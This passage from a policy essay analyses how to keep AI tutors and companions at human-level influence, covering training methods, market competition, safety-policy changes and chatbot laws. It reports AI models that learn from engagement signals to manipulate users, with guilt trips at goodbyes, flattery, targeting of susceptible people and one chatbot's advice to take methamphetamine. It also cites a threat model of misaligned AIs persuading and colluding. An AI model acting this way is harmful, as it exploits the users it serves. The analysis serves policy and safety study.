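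Nobody knows how to build this copy efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models that have to agree might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on that where a mistake could be catastrophic. They have no experiments on it, so for now it is a mathematical result that companies can't choose as a product.

### Rewarding approval instead of results

MONA, Farquhar and colleagues' form of myopic training, adds an overseer's approval to the immediate reward for each action. For example, a tutor acting as overseer can approve of the coach's refusal to give an answer because she expects it to help in May, but the coach is never trained on what actually happens then.

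This lets the coach improve on its demonstrators, because people can often recognise a better hint than they could have written. It also excludes any long-term tactic that works for reasons the tutor can't see.

MONA provides no numerical bound like the quantilizer's 1/q. Its protection depends on the overseer, and an overseer who works for a company that wants more return visits may recognise a guilt trip and still approve of it.

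The coach also has a competitive disadvantage, because it can't discover a teaching method that no tutor would have expected to work, while a rival that trains on exam results might. But exam results arrive late and are noisy, so a good tutor's judgement may well be the better training signal in teaching.

Limiting a frontier assistant to human speed and length brought it down to the level of coached debaters, but this cap applies to the finished product, not its training. It is most useful alongside one of the other limits, which restrict what the assistant can say in its permitted 50 words.

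### Should a copy keep learning?

A copy reflects how its tutors taught when the company recorded them. Critics of imitation think its most serious weakness is that the copy doesn't keep learning the way people do.

Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that a language model can copy a person at one moment but not how that person learns a new field over months or years. He imagines a model trained to imitate a game-playing program by watching it improve over a million rounds of practice. The program improves by changing its weights. Developers then freeze the copy's weights, so it would have to reproduce all of the program's later learning without changing its own. He thinks the only practical way to find out what a learning system will know after millions of steps is to run it for that many steps, which isn't imitation.

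A coach that only copies can't develop new knowledge as a person does, and a rival that learns will eventually overtake it. Adding a learning process driven by results may let the coach catch up, but it will no longer be a copy, so the reasons for thinking it safe will stop applying. For example, a coach that starts as a copy of kind tutors and then updates every night on return visits will drift towards whatever brings students back, so the limit on its manipulation holds only on the first day.

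Some commenters on the post questioned the claim that copies can't learn. One argued that a model's ability to write notes to itself and read them later could work much like changing its weights. Byrnes replied that notes don't help a reader who lacks the concepts to understand them. He predicts that a model trained on text without any linear algebra could not build on the subject even if given several textbooks, though nobody has run that experiment. Another commenter pointed out that ten years ago the same reasoning would have suggested that a model could never do a full working day of programming, which involves some learning. Byrnes answered that such work mostly recombines things the model already knows.

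Defenders of imitation also reject the second half of the dilemma. They argue that a faithful copy of a person would learn as that person does, so developers could in principle give a model human learning by training it only to imitate. Critics ask what would then change the model's weights. The safety argument fails again if the changes come from reward. It may survive if they come from a learning process the model has copied from people, but nobody has shown how to make this work over months or years.

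Even that solution would not keep influence at a human level by itself. A tutor learns which kinds of pressure work from perhaps thirty pupils a year. An AI coach that learned the same way, but from a million students, would soon know far more about pressure than any tutor. The company would also have to limit how much experience each copy learns from, for example by giving each one its own small group of students and never combining what the copies learn.

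The dilemma is probably milder for tutors and companions than for AI that does original research. School mathematics changes slowly, and a company can record its tutors again every year and train a new copy. Byrnes accepts that imitation can do this. The AI can use notes to remember that a student struggles with fractions. A rival gains more by learning what works on each student, but this is also where learning from results is most dangerous, because the process that finds explanations a student understands can also find ways of pressuring her that she can't resist.

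## If unlimited rivals gain users, how much safety is lost?

A company that limits its AI coach to human-level influence protects only the students who use that coach. If students leave for a rival with no limit, they lose the protection, while the company's safety record looks as good as before. The limit's value therefore depends on how it affects harm across the whole market.

### Adding up the harm

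Average harm is the sum of two terms:

limited assistant's share × its harm rate + rival's share × its harm rate.

Suppose the limited assistant manipulates 1 in 1,000 of its users each year into doing something that seriously hurts them, and the unlimited rival manipulates 5 in 1,000 this way. (All the harm rates in this section are invented.) If each has half the users, the average is 3 per 1,000. If the limited assistant's share falls to 35%, the average rises to 3.6, and if nobody offers a limited assistant, it is 5.

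The more pessimistic retention example left the limited assistant with roughly 35% of users. If the rival leads by only about 20%, which fits Chai's measurements better, the limited assistant keeps 45% and the average is 3.2.

The limit's safety benefit shrinks in proportion to the developer's market share and disappears only when its last user leaves. A developer that cares only about harm should therefore not abandon the limit to win users back. With the limit and 35% of the market, average harm is 3.6. Without the limit, it is 5.0 whatever the developer's share, because the developer's product is then as harmful as its rivals'.

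Loosening the limit a little is another matter. The harm prevented per 1,000 people in the market is

limited assistant's share × (5 − its harm rate).

If the strict limit keeps 35% of users, it lowers the average harm rate across the market by 0.35 × 4, or 1.4. A looser limit that doubled the harm rate to 2 but kept half of the users would lower the average by 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. The strictest limit is therefore not always the safest for the market, although a developer could easily use this argument to justify one small concession after another.

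### What the simple sum leaves out

The sum assumes that the users who leave are typical. But Williams and colleagues found that models trained on user ratings can learn to manipulate only susceptible people. Suppose 10% of users are susceptible, and the rival harms 41 in 1,000 of them and 1 in 1,000 of everyone else, which still averages 5 in 1,000. The limit then prevents harm only to susceptible users, so if they all choose the rival, it prevents none, even if the company keeps half of the market.

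Susceptible users may also be more likely than others to stay. Parents may pick the limited assistant for the teenagers they worry about most, and some people leave an app because its pressure annoys them. If the company kept half of the susceptible users but only 35% of users overall, the average would be 3.0, the same as if it had kept half of all users. A company should therefore try to find out which users are leaving as well as how many.

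Harm can also spread to people who never used the rival's product. A student whose coach convinces her that school is pointless may convince her friends. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about AI influence on governments, lists the beliefs of people around us among the things that shape our own. Suppose every two direct harms lead to one more, spread evenly across the population. If the limited assistant has a 35% share, the average rises from 3.6 to 5.4 harms per 1,000 people, compared with 7.5 if there were no limited assistant. The limit now prevents 2.1 harms per 1,000 instead of 1.4, but a student who chooses the limited assistant is less well protected. Her assistant harms 1 in 1,000 of its users, and another 1.8 in 1,000 are harmed through other people.

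The rival also gains data. *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that once people talk to AI regularly, it becomes easier to track their opinions and how they change. In a month, a product with a million conversations a day gathers as many conversations as the essay's estimate of what 100 million dollars would buy, though without asking users for their opinions afterwards. Suppose the rival's harm rate is 2 plus 6 times its market share, which makes it 5 with half of the market, 5.9 with 65% and 8 with all of it. If the limited assistant's share then falls from 50% to 35%, average harm rises by 1.2 instead of 0.6. But the limited assistant also does more good than it would if the rival's harm rate were fixed, because it keeps data away from the rival. Both effects would be smaller if the rival had already learned most of what it could from its first few million users.

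Finally, the developer may drop the limit. If the chance of that is 50%, the expected average at a 35% share is 4.3, halfway between 3.6 with the limit and 5.0 without it. The chance probably rises as users leave.

| Assumption added to the simple sum | Limited assistant has 50% | Limited assistant has 35% | No limited assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Susceptible users are half as likely to stay as the average user | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
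| All susceptible users choose the rival | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Each harm causes half a further harm | 4.5 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| The rival gets more harmful as it gains data | 3.0 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Even chance that the developer drops the limit | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

### Why rivals would train for influence

All of this assumes that some rival trains for influence. Barnes argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that this is likely because persuasion is profitable and easy to train for. Companies spent roughly $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020, and a small percentage of that would pay for major research projects. Training is easy because each attempt at persuasion takes minutes and feedback is plentiful.

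Training a model to explain things correctly is harder than training it to persuade, because anyone can tell a developer whether an answer convinced them, but only an expert can check whether it was right. A company that trains on ordinary customer ratings might therefore build a persuasive assistant without meaning to. Barnes expected users to give the best ratings on controversial topics to an assistant that argued well for their existing view and presented a weak version of the other side.

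Barnes also gave reasons for doubt. Few organisations are good at developing new machine learning, so a large industry doesn't necessarily produce serious research. For example, Google DeepMind, not a drug company, developed the protein-structure model AlphaFold. Lasting changes of mind are also hard to measure, and what people say they believe may differ from what they act on.

Later evidence supports both the argument and the doubts. Selecting replies with a reward model made a small open model much more persuasive, but in later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the measured opinion change had disappeared after ten months. The commercial argument is therefore strongest for effects a company can measure quickly, such as clicks and return visits, and weaker for deep changes in what people believe.

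### Racing to cut safety

A developer may weaken its limit before it loses any users, because it expects its rivals to cut corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this for teams that race to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
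3. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions hold a team back.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than letting another team win, is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

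s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If e falls to 0.5, the risk is zero for two teams and 60% for five.

More information raises the risk. If two teams with μ = e = 1 each learn their own capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. But when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, a larger field makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team that took risks. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

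If μ were high in a market for tutors, good teaching would win customers and pressure would add little, so companies could keep their limits. Companion apps that all converse about equally well might have a low μ.

The model fits these markets imperfectly. It is too pessimistic because it has a single winner and a single disaster, whereas an assistant with 35% of the market still protects its own users. On the other hand, teams in the model take precautions only because they suffer from any disaster they cause. A company whose coach persuades a student to give up her friends may lose nothing and gain a loyal customer, so it could have a stronger incentive to cut safety than a team in the model.

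### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has relaxed a safety commitment partly because of competitors. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this commitment. The company reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing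 ahead".

Anthropic was preparing for this situation, which it wrote "has not yet arisen". In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons for it: tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company alone might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards.

The old commitment was also weaker than many people had assumed. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They already thought a pause unlikely. They also stress that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse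 to weaken their own commitments. Eleven companies had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one.

This example comes from one company and is only partly comparable to a human-level limit. The policy covers catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, rather than the everyday influence of tutors and companions. Anthropic was concerned about falling behind in developing AI, not about losing subscribers to a more engaging chatbot.

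Still, the case shows that a developer can withdraw a promise because of competition it only expects. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already introduced at reasonable cost, and gave up the commitment that might have forced it to stop. A limit on influence that loses a company 1% of its clicks may therefore last much longer than one that loses it a third of its users.

Anthropic has also made some promises that depend on its competitors, and the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of such promises. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will match or exceed their safeguards. A tutoring company could likewise promise to stay at human level for as long as its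 main rivals do. It would be at no disadvantage against those rivals, but if one large company refused to join, all the others would be released from the promise.

### When competition protects users

Competition can also push biased companies to serve their users well. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions a person can do almost as well with several biased assistants as with one whose goals exactly match hers.

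One example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system's goals include the patient's recovery but also favour its sponsor's drug. If all the relevant companies take part, these preferences cancel out, and the average of the systems' goals matches what the doctor wants. The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' goals, plus a constant, stays within ε of the user's goals for every action and situation.

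In the version with the fewest other assumptions, the user evaluates all the assistants and then uses only the best one. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the user ends up more than 2ε worse off than she would be with a perfectly aligned assistant.
2. Any provider could then win her over by offering that perfectly aligned assistant.
3. In equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its assistant, so every provider must like the current outcome at least as much as the aligned one.
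4. The weighted average of their goals must then also favour the current outcome, or be indifferent. Since the user's goals are within ε of that average, the aligned assistant can't be more than 2ε better for her, which contradicts the first step.

Whether this would help a student depends on which biases the companies share. Suppose each company scores her evening by how much she learns, from 0 to 1, and adds 0.3 if she spends it on that company's app. With two companies, the average of their goals favours using an app over closing it by 0.15, and the theorem guarantees her a result within 0.15 of the ideal. With ten companies, the gap is at most 0.03. But if every company gains 0.3 when she uses any app, perhaps because she has come to believe that she can't study alone, averaging their goals doesn't reduce the bias. The theorem then guarantees only a result within 0.3 of the ideal, however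 many companies compete.

Collina and colleagues also tested the condition. They reworded a prompt to produce 100 versions of an AI film critic and looked for the weighted mix that best matched people's average ratings. The mix's squared error was 71% lower than the best single version's. In small simulated markets, adding a second provider usually improved the user's result significantly. But the 100 critics differed only in their prompts, so they are poor stand-ins for companies with commercial interests.

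The theory makes the strong assumption that the user draws correct conclusions from what the assistants tell her and chooses the assistant that really serves her best. Manipulation works by undermining these abilities. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues tended to prefer flattering assistants. If students likewise choose the coach that flatters them, companies will compete on flattery. One of the theorems allows for a user who doesn't always pick the best action, but it still requires her to form accurate beliefs.

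The theory also requires providers to commit to fixed behaviour, which fits a model with frozen weights better than an assistant that adapts to each student over months. It assumes a single user, or many who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory to users with different goals, but requires a suitable weighted average of the providers' goals for each user.

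The race model and the competition model lead to opposite conclusions largely because they rest on different assumptions about how companies win. In the race model, precautions only slow a company down, while in the competition model, a company wins by serving users better, and users can tell when it does. A school that compares exam results is much better able to tell than a lonely teenager choosing an AI companion.

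### A second opinion

A limited assistant could also protect people who mostly use its rival. For example, a student whose coach tells her that she will fail without a paid upgrade could ask the limited assistant whether that is true. Suppose a fifth of the rival's users did this and it halved the harm they suffered. The rival's harm rate would fall from 5 to 4.5, and the average rate at a 35% share would fall from 3.6 to 3.3. That would make up for half the damage from losing the other 15% of the market.

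In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes considered this kind of protection promising, but only if people come to trust truthful assistants before persuasive ones become powerful. Once persuasive assistants are powerful, whoever controls them could take over any effort to certify which assistants are truthful.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* is more sceptical, because the second AI may never see what the first one said. A user who sees two AIs disagree may dismiss it as an ordinary mistake, or side with the one she already trusts. People who stop to check may also fall behind those who don't. However, the essay assumes AIs that are far more capable than people, deliberately spread falsehoods and may collude. A shopping assistant trained on clicks has no plan to deceive people or collude, and another assistant with access to the same product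 descriptions could expose many of its exaggerations.

Judging by the experiments with debaters, an adviser under a cap on speed and length could answer only about a third of a fast rival's claims, so a developer might want to relax the cap when a user asks for a fact-check. An adviser limited instead to copying people, with no cap on speed, would not have this problem.

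## Can law, liability or buyers keep limited assistants in the market?

A company that limits its assistant loses fewer users if its rivals have to accept a limit too. In the earlier example, the limited assistant has 45% of the market and harms 1 in 1,000 of its users, while its rival harms 5 in 1,000, so the average across all users is 3.2 in 1,000. If a law cut the rival's rate to 3 and nothing else changed, the average would fall to 2.1. Most of the benefit would come from making the rival safer, since also bringing the limited assistant's share back to half would lower the average only to 2.0.

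How much the law improves safety depends on what it forbids. A rule can forbid training on users' reactions, but most existing rules forbid only some of the tactics and harms that such training produces.

### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright, and fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. As the law firm Wiggin summarizes it, a system falls under the ban if it meets three conditions:

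1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its objective or its effect is to distort people's behaviour.
3. It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition helps against outcome optimization because an effect is enough to meet it. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, concludes in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. A company therefore can't excuse its coach by saying that nobody asked for guilt trips and the coach learned to use them because they brought users back, though its lawyers would probably argue over the meaning of "purposefully".

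The third condition, significant harm, excludes most everyday manipulation. A coach that falsely tells a student that her classmates have finished the syllabus deceives her, but the harm is hardly significant if she only revises for an extra hour, though it may be if the coach persuades her to give up her friends. Training a coach on return visits breaks no rule until it leads to something like the loss of those friends, and a regulator would then have to prove the technique, its effect on the student's behaviour and the harm.

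The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban, but they are not binding. A human-level limit doesn't guarantee compliance, because a system that manipulates no better than a skilled human can still cause significant harm. The limit isn't required either, since a superhuman persuader that causes no such harm is legal under this article.

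### China's rules on emotional interaction

China regulates a narrower group of products in more detail. Five agencies issued its Interim Measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction to the public in China and imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). A companion app clearly qualifies, but a tool that writes product descriptions probably doesn't, even if its developer trains it heavily on clicks.

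The lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, describe the Measures as the first to treat "anthropomorphic inducement" (roughly, the pull a system gains by seeming human) as the core risk. Some of the duties are easy to check, such as Article 19's requirement that providers give users a convenient way to leave (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*). The draft from December 2025 also required providers to warn against excessive use and to intervene when users showed signs of addiction (The Standard, *China issues drafts rules to regulate AI with human like interaction*). But a provider can install an exit button and still train its companion to encourage return visits.

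Separate Chinese ethics rules may come closer to regulating how AI companions are trained. According to Latham & Watkins, the rules require expert review of certain high-risk AI activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. Reviewers could ask what a developer trained its companion to maximize, which users can't see.

Two critics in China, 董 and 汪 (2026), argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the Measures leave both the key concepts and the regulated parties unclear. They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and a risk assessment in advance. Separate duties would matter where one company trains a model and another builds a companion app on it, since either could optimize the model for engagement.

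*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) contrasts China's draft with laws in New York and California. According to 辛, American law leaves the relationship to the user's choice and intervenes only in extreme cases such as self-harm, while China tries to build social values into the design. This was a fair description of California's first law, but newer American laws also regulate how a companion behaves.

### American laws on companion chatbots

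In 2025, California's lawmakers considered a rule on engagement and then dropped it. The July version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". An analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), traced chatbots' flattery to reinforcement learning that favours pleasant short-term interactions. It also quoted a chatbot's advice to take methamphetamine, from experiments by Williams and colleagues.

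By September, the summary in the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) no longer mentioned this duty, and the enacted law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), doesn't contain it. The law requires companies to tell users who might otherwise think they are talking to a person that they are talking to a machine. Companies must also follow a protocol on suicide and self-harm and, every three hours, remind users they know are minors to take a break. A company can meet these requirements and still train its chatbot solely to lengthen sessions.

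Oregon and Washington went further than California's first chatbot law in 2026. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists limits on engagement tactics among the main differences. California then passed a second law, Adam's Law, in September 2026 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). The engagement rules in all three newer laws protect only minors.

| Law | Starts | Rules on engagement | What an injured user can claim |
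|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | None | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | No rewards or affirmations meant to maximize use; no guilt when a user wants to leave | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | No excessive praise meant to prolong use, guilt at goodbyes, discouraging of breaks or promotion of isolation | A claim under the state's consumer protection law, with no fixed sum |
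| California, Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | No disproportionate flattery, discouraging of breaks or encouragement of emotional reliance; default limits on time and memory | Actual damages, which for emotional harm requires serious distress |

The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* comes closest to addressing the training objective, because it forbids rewards given "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" a minor spends with the companion. But it does not forbid the training itself, so a company may still train on session length if the resulting model uses none of the forbidden tactics.

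Adam's Law instead limits contact. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for at most one hour at a stretch and two hours a day across all of an operator's companions, without push notifications or lasting memory of earlier conversations. Users of 16 and 17 can have memory under certain safeguards. The California committee put average use of Character.ai at around two hours a day, so the daily limit would reduce the time many heavy users spend chatting. It also makes long sessions less valuable to a rival. But a rival still benefits from return visits, and Chai's test suggests that it can win them without long conversations.

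The same law may also restrict outcome optimization by limiting the use of children's personal information. An operator may use a child's personal information from the chatbot only where necessary to provide or maintain the service the child asked for, to protect safety or to comply with the law. Whether training next month's model on a child's return visits is necessary to maintain the service is debatable. A strict reading would stop such training, but it would also stop training on the exam scores children report. California's privacy law does not count de-identified data as personal information, so a company could try to avoid the restriction by removing identities first.

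California's new law also seems to leave children with less protection for six months. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the law takes effect in January 2027, but most of its duties begin in July. It deletes the older duties towards known minors, apparently from January.

### How would anyone prove a breach?

The time limits are much easier to enforce than the rules on flattery. In *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued that a workable burden of proof needs clear, testable requirements based on concrete product features. A one-hour limit meets that standard, but a rule on "excessive praise" doesn't, because a kind teacher and a manipulative app might praise the same essay in the same words.

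Crude tactics are still easy to catch. A regulator could open 100 accounts and say goodbye from each one. If the app responds to a third of goodbyes by trying to make the user feel guilty, about 33 of the transcripts will show it.

Manipulation aimed at susceptible people is harder to find. If 2% of users are susceptible, 100 test accounts that resemble ordinary users will include two susceptible ones on average, and will include none about 13% of the time. Testers would have to imitate vulnerable people and guess which signs of weakness the model has learned to recognise.

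An auditor with access to a company's records would find it simpler to check the objective than to detect manipulation. The training code shows whether the reward was session length, thumbs-up ratings or exam scores, so nobody has to agree on where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. In Oregon, such records might also help show the purpose of a reward scheme. But a company could reply that it never planned any rewards and that the model discovered them on its own.

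From 2029, Adam's Law requires operators to have an independent audit every two years and lets auditors see all the documents they reasonably need. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption spares small companies with limited assistants the cost of an audit, but it also covers small companion apps that may rely heavily on engagement.

### Rules that would also stop good coaches

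If checking the objective is so much easier, a legislature could ban training on what users do. That would end the worst incentives, but it would also end much useful training. The ban would outlaw PEARL's exercise prompts and a vocabulary app that learned from delayed tests.

A narrower ban could list the measures developers may not train on, such as minutes, messages and return visits, and still allow exam scores and step counts. I think this is the most promising rule for a human-level limit, because it removes a rival's reward for making users dependent without requiring anyone to define manipulation. But it would miss flattery learned from users' ratings, which is how GPT-4o learned to flatter, and extending the ban to ratings would deprive developers of an easy way to find out when their models are wrong. Developers can also choose between finished models by their effect on return visits,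 so the ban would have to cover that choice as well as training.

Even the existing lists of tactics can cover harmless products. California's abandoned clause against encouraging usage would have caused problems for a coach that told a student to practise again tomorrow. Adam's Law requires measures to stop a companion from suggesting that a child "needs to return frequently", and a revision timetable might well imply that. Whether a tutor counts as a companion depends on how it talks, and Gluck thinks California's definition may cover tutors and other general tools.

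The House version of the law, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), exempted chatbots used specifically for education. The final law, as Gluck quotes it, exempts only narrow tools that follow a curriculum and offer no open-ended companionship. It could therefore cover a tutor that imitates a warm human teacher but exempt a less warm one.

These laws don't distinguish between products by how developers train them. For example, Adam's Law requires operators to stop a companion from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health unless the product is a federally regulated medical device. The same rule applies to a chatbot that copies expert therapists, such as Therabot, and to one trained to keep clients talking.

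### Claims for damages

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to avoid causing it, even if no rule specifies how it must train its models. The best-known American case concerns Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). In their complaint, they also blame design choices that they say were meant to foster dependence. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards became "less reliable" in long conversations, according to The Standard's *California enacts new curbs on social media for children*.

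The main accusation in the American states' case against Meta was that the company deliberately designed features to addict children. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to 18 billion dollars and strengthen its protections for children, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. CBS News puts the number of states at 29, while Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* puts it at 47 and the maximum payment at 17.1 billion dollars. Because Meta settled, the case produced no ruling on whether optimizing for engagement is unlawful.

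The Standard reports that Meta will spread its payments over ten years, so it will pay at most 1.8 billion dollars a year. That is about 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue, and roughly what Alibaba gained in advertising revenue by training its product titles on clicks. A company could treat such a sum as a cost of doing business. The agreed limits on how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram may change Meta's behaviour more.

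Individual claims face a problem with causation. Suppose again that the limited assistant harms 1 in 1,000 users and the rival 5 in 1,000. If training for engagement explains the difference, the chance that it caused a particular user's harm is

(5 − 1) / 5 = 80%.

A civil court usually asks whether something is more likely than not, so this would be enough. But if the limited assistant harms 3 in 1,000 users, the figure drops to 40%. Any claimant without other evidence, such as a transcript in which the companion exploits her loneliness, would then lose, and the rival would pay no damages for two extra harms per 1,000 users. Nobody has measured these rates for a real companion app.

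Deterrence also depends on how many of the people harmed sue and win. Suppose a company has a million users who bring in 50 dollars a year each, and engagement training would add 20% more users, worth 10 million dollars a year. If the training also raises the yearly harm rate from 1 in 1,000 users to 5 in 1,000, the number of people harmed grows from 1,000 to 6,000. Damages averaging 2,000 dollars for each additional person harmed would cancel the added revenue. If only one in fifty of those additional people wins a case, the average award would have to be 100,000 dollars.

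Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, without waiting for individual claims. A violation that affected 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million if it was negligent, or $150 million if it was intentional.

### The developers' own thresholds

Courts act after the harm, whereas a developer can test a model and hold it back before release. OpenAI once had a rule for doing this with persuasion, which the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked as one of four dangerous capabilities. A model scored medium if its writing was roughly as persuasive as that of ordinary human authors, and high if it could change people's beliefs. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. The limit was therefore close to human-level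 persuasion, though the comparison was with typical authors, not skilled persuaders.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked capabilities and left it to other policies, such as its rules on how models should behave and its ban on using its models for political campaigning. A year later, assistants including GPT-5.4 beat championship debaters and professional canvassers. Under the old framework, OpenAI would have had to consider whether it could release a model with a result like that.

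Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model meets the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. The definition doesn't mention human ability, so a model that is only as persuasive as a human could meet the threshold by reaching millions of people. A superhuman persuader could stay below it if the expected harm was small.

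Both companies designed these thresholds for catastrophes, so the thresholds would do little for a student whose coach makes her feel guilty for logging off. A company can also change its own threshold at any time, as OpenAI did. The companies may accept outside rules more readily than their history of lobbying suggests. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI publicly supported Adam's Law. The lawsuit may explain that support, but a leading company also gains from a rule that binds its competitors.

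### Foreign rivals and open models

The Chinese and Californian rules apply based on where the user is. A foreign companion app that serves teenagers in California has to follow Adam's Law, so moving its headquarters abroad does not legally exempt a company. Collecting a penalty would be harder if the company had no staff or money in the United States, although app stores could refuse to carry the product.

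Companies can avoid limits on training by moving it abroad more easily than they can avoid limits on conduct. A company could train its companion chatbot on adults' return visits in a country that allows it, remove the forbidden phrases, and offer the chatbot to teenagers in California. The model would still have whatever it had learned about holding people's attention in ways that no list mentions.

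Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are even harder to control. The British political experiments showed that a reward model can make even a small open-weight model highly persuasive. These laws bind the operator, meaning whoever offers the chatbot to the public, but there is no operator when someone runs a modified model on their own computer. This gap matters a great deal for propaganda but less for competition between products, because most teenagers will use an app, and the company behind the app is an operator whichever model it uses.

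### What buyers can demand

Even without new legislation, schools, clinics and employers can refuse to buy assistants trained on engagement. They can also write this condition into their contracts, because a breach of contract is simpler to pursue than a claim of manipulation. A single large education authority could make a limited product viable.

Buyers find results harder to judge. If a school tested two versions of a tutor on separate groups of 100 pupils, and scores varied as much as in the trial by Northcutt and colleagues, it could reliably detect only differences of about 6.4 points or more. That is about as large as the whole benefit of an hour of AI tutoring over unrelated videos. A single school therefore can't tell a good tutor from a slightly better one, but a national health service or a large group of schools could run trials large enough to detect small differences.

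How a developer is paid affects its incentives. With advertising, it earns more from every additional minute of use. With a flat subscription, each additional minute uses computing power the developer has to pay for and earns nothing, so long as the customer renews. The developer then has no financial reason to prolong a conversation, but it still has one to make users feel unable to cancel. Charging a school per pupil for a year is safer in this respect, because the person who decides on renewal isn't the one who has become attached.

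Buyers could also use contracts to require vendors to disclose which measurements of users' behaviour they used to train the model, select its replies or decide which version to release. Disclosure about training alone would not be enough, because a vendor could truthfully say that it never trains on engagement while using engagement to select among draft replies, as Chai did, or to choose new versions, as Meta did.

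A school can't verify the reply without seeing the company's records. The audits under Adam's Law would be well suited to checking it, but the law doesn't require auditors to describe the training objective. California could add that requirement in one line.
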